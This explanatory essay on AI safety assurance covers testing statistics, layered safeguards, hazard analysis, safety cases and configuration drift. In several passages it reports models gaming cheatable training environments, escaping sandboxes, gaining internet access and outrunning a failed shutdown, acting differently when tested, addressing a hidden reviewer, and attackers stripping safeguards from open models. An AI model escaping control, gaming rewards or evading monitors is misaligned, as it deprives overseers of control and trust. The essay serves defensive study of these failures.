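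It also raises the cost of misuse, though by an uncertain amount. The retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or roughly $100 at $3 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect good data to be the main obstacle. The training texts and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need.

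The argument against relying on filtering is that an attacker has unlimited time and attempts, and can use methods invented after the release. The tests show only that certain attacks failed. An attacker can also connect the model to a search engine to retrieve the filtered information, although O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find it that way may gain little from the model. Filtering one model achieves little if people can download an equally capable unfiltered one.

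A developer can instead assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained its own copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that they still performed worse than o3, a closed model that it didn't consider highly dangerous in either area. That result depends on how hard OpenAI tried, but it holds even if every safeguard is removed. This seems the better basis for deciding whether to release a downloadable model, with filtering as an extra obstacle. If the model would be too dangerous without its safeguards, the fact that they survive 10,000 steps of further training isn't enough to justify publishing the weights, because nobody can take them back.

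## What testing and layered safeguards can establish

Much of the evidence for AI safeguards is a count of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the company runs its email agent *n* times and sees no leak. If each run has an independent chance *p* of leaking, the chance of *n* clean runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the test would have shown at least one leak with more than 95% probability. This is why the upper bound used earlier for language models was 3/*n*.

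A fairly large test can miss a real fault. In Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests, six runs in 141,006 had broken into real systems, or about 4 in 100,000. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would show nothing about 65% of the time:

(1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 0.65.

The testers would then report an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is correct but seven times the actual rate. They would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The actual rate is also a rough estimate. Six independent events would be consistent with a rate between about 1.6 and 9.3 in 100,000, but these six weren't independent, since four involved the same mistaken target.

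### The billion-hour target

A common requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the total risk is higher.

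By the 3/*n* rule, showing by testing that a system fails at most once per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail on at most one 10-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

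Fixing bugs during the test doesn't make the method work, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and those that rarely cause failures remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

They also work out what a clean test should do to the beliefs of someone who starts with no opinion about the software. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

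*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify even odds of getting through the next thousand without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of getting through the next million. Greater confidence requires other grounds, such as a proof, a very simple design or the developer's record. A good record helps less than one might expect, because if a team's last ten products all met the target, similar reasoning still gives the next one a one-in-twelve chance of missing it.

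Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

The email agent is easier to test than an autopilot because the company may accept one leak in a million emails and can run tests much faster than real mail arrives. Butler and Finelli calculate that more than a million years of testing shrinks to 16 months if a system handles only one input a day and testers can run one every tenth of a second. But they add that someone also has to decide whether each output was right. At a minute per reply, reading the three million replies needed for a bound of one in a million would take 50,000 hours. A model could read them instead, but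 any leak it missed would be counted as a clean run.

### When use differs from the test

The bound holds only if the test inputs resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to the next. Mechanical engineers can avoid this problem by testing under more stress than they expect in use, since a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Software lacks this continuity, so the agent may handle a thousand long legal letters correctly and fail on a two-line note. The agent's mail will also change whenever the company enters a new market or gives the agent a new tool.

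The bound also does not cover attackers, who search for inputs that make the system fail, as adaptive attackers did when they defeated prompt-injection defences. Current models often detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they are not.

### Several imperfect layers

Since no single safeguard can be shown to be good enough, developers combine several. Suppose the company has three, each of which misses one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action once in a million:

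0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a language none of them handles well. That cause alone lets through one dangerous action in 1,000. The remaining failures add less than one in a million:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001.

The stack fails about a thousand times more often than the first calculation suggested. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the failure rate at about one in 1,000, whereas halving how often the shared cause occurs would halve the rate. When one cause defeats several layers, reliability engineers call it common-cause failure.

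In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the idea to seven techniques for aligning AI, including training on human feedback and having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. They check the techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively conclude that many of the conditions affect several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often the techniques would fail together.

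### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known experiment on shared failures involved ordinary software. Some engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and combining their outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

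Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that independent programs would have produced about 127 joint failures.

The students hadn't copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong.

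Differences in difficulty are enough to produce joint failures, even if no two programmers make the same mistake. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each of two programs fails on a random tenth of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent overall, they would fail together once in a million inputs, but they actually do so once in 10,000:

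0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. The two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. They had never claimed that voting was useless, only that its benefit might be smaller than the independence calculation predicts.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI coding agents that used 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry tests. They failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with an expected 115. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387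 inputs to 131.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a larger study, by Nogueira and colleagues, of 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which is a reason to doubt that better models will be better checks on each other.

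### Shared weaknesses among AI safeguards

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards for agents miss the same dangerous action. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions in the test set that a safeguard should block. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in about 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%. Using judges from other companies did little to solve the problem.

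Pairing a judge with a list of 174 fixed rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, but the rules and one of the judges together missed 1.3%, about the rate expected if their misses were independent. This is plausible because the rules match patterns in the text and don't use a language model.

Yang's results also show that a layer's own score is a poor measure of what it adds to the other layers. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule list's misses by about a fifth, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. Independence isn't enough either, because an independent layer can still miss too much. On one set of unfamiliar actions, the original rules missed 53%, so they let through about half of what the judge missed.

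This test had no adaptive attacker, and someone who knew the rules could write a command that avoids them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on two older open models against adaptive attackers. It found that the safeguards didn't fail independently and that measuring them separately understated how much got through the whole stack.

Yang also tried to show statistically that the rules and the judges fail independently, but the data weren't sufficient. Butler and Finelli explain why showing independence this way is infeasible for very reliable systems. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. The engineers might then conclude that the versions are independent and estimate a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one.

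So the company should test the complete stack and use layers of safeguards that work in different ways. It shouldn't multiply the layers' separate failure rates and treat the result as a safety level.

### Looking for hazards before they happen

Statistics can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for such dangers. Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the 1986 experiment, later developed a hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

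Suppose the email agent also clears out old mail. It proposes a list of messages, an employee approves the list, and the agent deletes them. An STPA analysis would go roughly like this:

1. Name the loss and the hazard that could lead to it. The loss is that the company permanently loses a message it needs. The hazard is that the agent deletes messages nobody has approved for deletion.
2. Draw the control structure. The employee controls the agent by approving lists and typing "stop". The agent controls the mailbox with delete commands. The employee learns what is happening from the proposed list and from the agent's reports.
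3. Ask how each command could be unsafe: if someone gives it at the wrong moment, fails to give it, or lets it run too long or end too soon. "Delete" is unsafe if the message isn't on the list, or if the employee has changed her mind. "Stop" is unsafe if it takes effect only after the whole batch has gone.
4. Look for causes. The agent framework may have dropped the list while condensing the agent's history. The agent may read new messages only between batches. The employee may have approved 400 deletions without looking.

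This might have revealed the problem in Summer Yue's inbox, although that is easy to say in hindsight. The company could then move the delete permission from the agent to a small program, the gate. The gate stores the approved list, deletes only the messages on it, and checks for a "stop" before each deletion.

### From a design to a safety case

A safety case explains why anyone should believe that this design works. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in every respect. The company might write:

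- Claim: the agent cannot cause the deletion of a message that no employee has approved for deletion.
- Argument: only the gate can delete messages, it deletes only messages on the approved list, and the agent cannot change that list.
- Evidence: a proof about the gate's code, an inspection of the mail server's permissions, and 3,000 trial deletions without an error.

Then a sceptical colleague goes through it and asks whether the agent can create a mail rule that automatically deletes incoming messages. If it can, the claim is false, and the company has to remove that permission too. The colleague also asks whether the employee reads the list before she approves it. If she doesn't, the claim may still be true, but it protects the company less than it seems to. The 3,000 trials only bound the error rate at about one in 1,000, for mailboxes like those in the trial, so most of the support for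 the claim has to come from the proof and the inspection.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call such doubts "defeaters". They want the developer to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and to keep the doubts in the document so that reviewers can see how the developer handled them. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in writing safety cases. A team that wants to release its product can easily collect evidence for a claim without looking for the mail rule.

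### Do the methods of aviation and nuclear power transfer?

Textbooks such as Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) draw general lessons for AI from how people manage aircraft and nuclear plants. One reason to do so is that these industries' most valuable work happens before anyone examines a component. Bloomfield and Rushby report that when software has been involved in accidents of modern aircraft, the fault has been in the safety requirements, or in the hazard analysis and assumptions behind them, and never in the software's failure to meet those requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers hadn't dealt with the failure of a single sensor. AI developers can look for hazards of this kind without understanding how a neural network works.

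Operators also don't need a detailed model of everything they control. They can monitor a reactor's core through a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and shut it down if one leaves its safe range. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather show that a disaster is impossible than that it is improbable. A civil reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material, and that argument is more convincing than any estimate of the odds. Denying an AI agent permission to delete data rules out deletion in much the same way.

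The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* gives the case against. Its author used to work at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and part of a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what their product had to do in every situation that mattered. A sensor, for example, had to report a quantity every few milliseconds within a stated error. They also had detailed models of how the product worked, which they compared with measurements from many different tests.

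Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. In 1994 Jeff Bezos couldn't have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. The AI would be valuable precisely because it could work out what to do when nobody else knew.

One reply is to specify only what the AI must not do. The essay argues that a capable AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it follows only their wording. If it follows their spirit, a long list adds little to "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys even that. This seems too pessimistic about narrow prohibitions, since the gate enforces one without relying on the AI to follow its wording or its spirit.

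Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of the objection. Developers of general-purpose models don't know where people will use them, which makes hazard analysis difficult. Nobody understands the models well enough to predict their behaviour in a particular case either. The available tests, including attempts by experts to make a model misbehave, therefore give "very low confidence". Bloomfield and Rushby recommend studying representative uses in detail, as well as putting guards around the model.

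The essay calls the methods of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time in a new situation. It says that people will have to find some equivalent for advanced AI, perhaps by specifying its motives instead of its actions. One reader suggested starting with high reliability on narrow tasks. The author replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain.

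Another reader proposed treating a data centre full of AIs as a reliable system made of unreliable parts, with some AIs catching the mistakes of others. But if the AIs are copies of one model, they share all its weaknesses, and their failures may overlap even more than those of Knight and Leveson's programs.

A third reader pointed to STPA, which requires a list of unwanted outcomes but not a complete account of correct behaviour. This makes the method usable for the email agent. However, the analyst also has to go through the commands the system can give. The email agent has only a few for clearing out old mail, whereas an AI that can write programs, hire people and start businesses can keep adding commands after the analysis is finished.

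## Keeping guarantees valid as the system changes

The email agent has only a few commands, but it too will change after the analyst examines it. Within a month the company might switch to a newer model, reword the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request), connect a calendar and update a dozen software libraries. The proof about the gate and the 3,000 trial deletions describe the system as it was when somebody checked it. Configuration drift is the gradual departure of a running system from the version that engineers checked.

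A company can detect some changes to its AI system with a manifest, a list of hashes of the model file, prompt, agent framework, libraries, tools and permissions. The company records which manifest each guarantee applies to, and the agent won't start if its current hashes differ from those in the manifest. A company that rents its model over the internet can't make a complete manifest, because only the provider can see the weights and the software that runs them.

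Different changes undermine different parts of a safety argument:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model, or further training or quantisation of the old one | All test results, because the clean runs came from other weights |
| New system prompt | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| New agent framework or library | Proofs about the code and the list of trusted components |
| New processor, compiler or number format | Proofs about the network that depend on rounding |
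| New tool or permission | The policy and the hazard analysis |
| New kinds of customers or mail | Statistical bounds from the old mail |
| New attack technique | The threat model, even if nothing in the system has changed |

The proof about the gate remains valid when the model is replaced, but decisions that relied on the old model's weakness do not, as the UK AI Security Institute found with its open internet connection.

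OpenAI's procedures include some triggers of this kind. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Under EU rules, it also commits to reassess the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

### How two harmless changes break a rule

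Suppose an engineer lets the agent save its customer reports in a folder that only staff can open. The same week, the marketing team publishes that folder on the company's website, believing it holds only brochures. Either change alone would be harmless, but together they make customer data public.

Let *W* be the set of places the agent can write to and *P* the set of places outsiders can read. This kind of leak can't happen as long as

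*W* ∩ *P* = ∅.

The engineer added the folder to *W* and the marketing team added it to *P*. Each could have reviewed their own change carefully and found nothing wrong. If the company makes 40 changes a month, there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of changes to check, and nobody will check them all by hand. But a program can recompute *W* and *P* after every change and look for an overlap. It needs complete lists, so it will miss a nightly job that copies files to a public server if nobody has recorded that job.

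### Faults in the serving software

Two changes combined in a similar way on Anthropic's servers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to December 2024, when engineers noticed that servers using Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable next token. Some operations ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so they could give different tokens the highest probability. The engineers added a workaround.

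In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary by then. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and that method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

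Two other faults overlapped with this one. From August 5, the routing software sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 to how the servers shared their load increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average. The third fault, a configuration error on August 25, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic did not report what share of traffic this fault or the token-selection bug affected.

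Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores barely changed. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and users' complaints pointed to no single cause. Anthropic described worse answers, not harmful ones, but a server that drops the most probable token could also drop the token that starts a refusal. The company's manifest wouldn't have revealed the faults, because the model's name and weights stayed the same.

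The agent framework can cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change from March 26, 2026, that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it on every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code along with the related code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

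On April 16 Anthropic added a prompt instruction limiting Claude Code's text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later. Anthropic says the instruction did damage in combination with other prompt changes.

### Faults in the training software

Because monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), developers try not to reward or penalise it in training. A model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down.

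Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, where the code that assigns rewards could see the model's reasoning. The error affected only tasks on graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how the models reason, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on their ability to keep secrets.

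*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, points out that this was at least the second separate error of its kind. It suggests that somebody could have found the fault in a few hours by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. The arithmetic supports this, if the inspector knows what to look for:

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 0.9998.

An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. The critique also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning text and checks whether the reward changes.

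One commenter replied that the leak probably did no harm, since the reward for an office task depends on whether the model completed it. That may be true when simple code assigns the reward. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which are trained to judge quality and could easily give a lower score to reasoning that openly states an intention to cheat.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments (the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning) faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the underlying software. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and scoring rules that a model could cheat. Each one had to pass a new review before returning to training.

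To study the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before that training and several public models did not go as far. Flawed environments make up a much smaller share of normal training, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is there.

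OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. If such a document had listed which software could read the reasoning text, someone would at least have had a reason to check.

### Catching a bad change

In a staged release, a developer gives a change to a small group first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic already did this in 2025. A small group can easily miss a fault in 0.8% of requests, though. Suppose users complain about 5% of normal answers and half of the faulty ones. The fault raises the complaint rate from 5% to

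0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50% ≈ 5.4%.

In a trial of 1,000 requests, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 0.7 percentage points, which hides the increase. A trial would need about 33,000 requests for the increase to reach three times the chance variation. Anthropic has since added more sensitive tests on its live systems, along with "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it goes to more people.

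OpenAI reviews whole models in stages. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

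Rollback means returning to the last version that worked, and it is also possible during training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to address notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Engineers restarted from an earlier copy of the weights and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn the habit again. But a rollback can't undo outside effects, such as an email already sent, and it also restores the old version's security holes.

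In August 2026 OpenAI recommended checking security rules continuously, because unrelated changes made over days or weeks can combine to create a gap. It recommended that companies have AI agents try to break the most important rules in their own systems. These agents may find an attack route that nobody listed, which a program comparing *W* and *P* can't do. But if they find nothing, that is much weaker evidence that the rules hold than a completed check of a complete list.

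The following month, OpenAI had another escape. A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, even though OpenAI had strengthened its defences after the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Its control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. A company that tests its alarms should therefore also test its shutdown, by occasionally stopping a harmless run.

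Monitoring on this scale requires about 20% more computation, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. People also have to review the alerts it produces, and they sometimes make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some valid flags on training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

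False alarms may explain some of this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a monitor flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 90 valid flags and 90 false ones, so a reviewer learns that half the flags are wrong. The problem is worse for rare events. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about 1 in 100 of its alerts will be correct.

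Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A company could also insert known faults into the queue and count how many its reviewers dismiss. Airports test baggage inspectors in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their screens.

### Patching, stopping and logging

Safety engineers want to check a change before anyone relies on it, but this can delay a fix that security engineers want to release before attackers exploit a known flaw. Suppose attackers begin to exploit a flaw in the library that opens the agent's attachments, and repeating the company's tests takes a week. For that week, the company has to run either the version with the flaw or a patched version that nobody has fully checked.

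In 2016 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration told medical device manufacturers that they could generally release changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity without its prior review, though they must still test them. For some other updates, the agency can approve in advance a plan that states what the manufacturer may change and how it will test the result. Aircraft makers work out which functions a change can affect and recheck those. Many airliners also run their programs in separate partitions with fixed shares of memory and processor time, so changing one program needn't mean reapproving the rest.

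The company could install the patch at once and require an employee to approve every outgoing message until the tests finish. Proofs may soon cause less delay than tests, since AI agents repaired the proofs about the xv6 operating system within hours of each change.

Shutting down an AI system when something goes wrong can also do damage. OpenAI's control system cuts off research models when the control system itself becomes unavailable, which is sensible because interrupting a research model does little harm. A hospital that relies on an AI system to watch for deteriorating patients would need a nurse or a simpler alarm to take over if the system stopped. Automatic stops also allow an attacker who can crash the monitor to shut down the service.

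Other industries choose a fallback based on what is safe in each case. Railway signals generally turn red when they fail, because a stationary train is usually safe. An airliner can't stop in flight, so Airbus's computer-controlled aircraft switch to simpler control rules when sensors or computers fail. Shutting down a nuclear reactor isn't enough, because the fuel keeps producing heat. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 shut down as designed after the earthquake, but melted down after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling.

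A door that locks when the power fails keeps intruders out but may trap people inside, so security conflicts with safety. Building codes commonly resolve this by letting people leave without a key while the door stays locked from the outside. The email agent can likewise treat each action separately when its monitor fails, holding outgoing messages but finishing any file transfer it has already started. If it copies each file before deleting the original, it can stop the transfer at any point without losing files.

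Detailed logs help investigators, but the email agent's logs would contain the customer data the company wants to protect. Anthropic ran into this conflict in 2025, when its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so they often couldn't examine the faulty answers needed to reproduce bugs.

The aviation industry records a great deal of data and restricts who may use it. US law generally bars accident investigators from publishing cockpit voice recordings, though they can release relevant parts of a transcript. The payment card industry's rules require companies to keep access logs for at least a year, but forbid them from storing a card's security code after a payment is authorised, even in encrypted form.

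The company could keep a long-term record of each action, including when it happened, which manifest was in force and which rule allowed it. It could encrypt the messages themselves, require two people to unlock them, and delete them after 30 days. This would leave much less for a thief to find, but also much less for anyone investigating after the messages were deleted. Months after the January incident in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic could reconstruct what happened only because it still had the transcripts.
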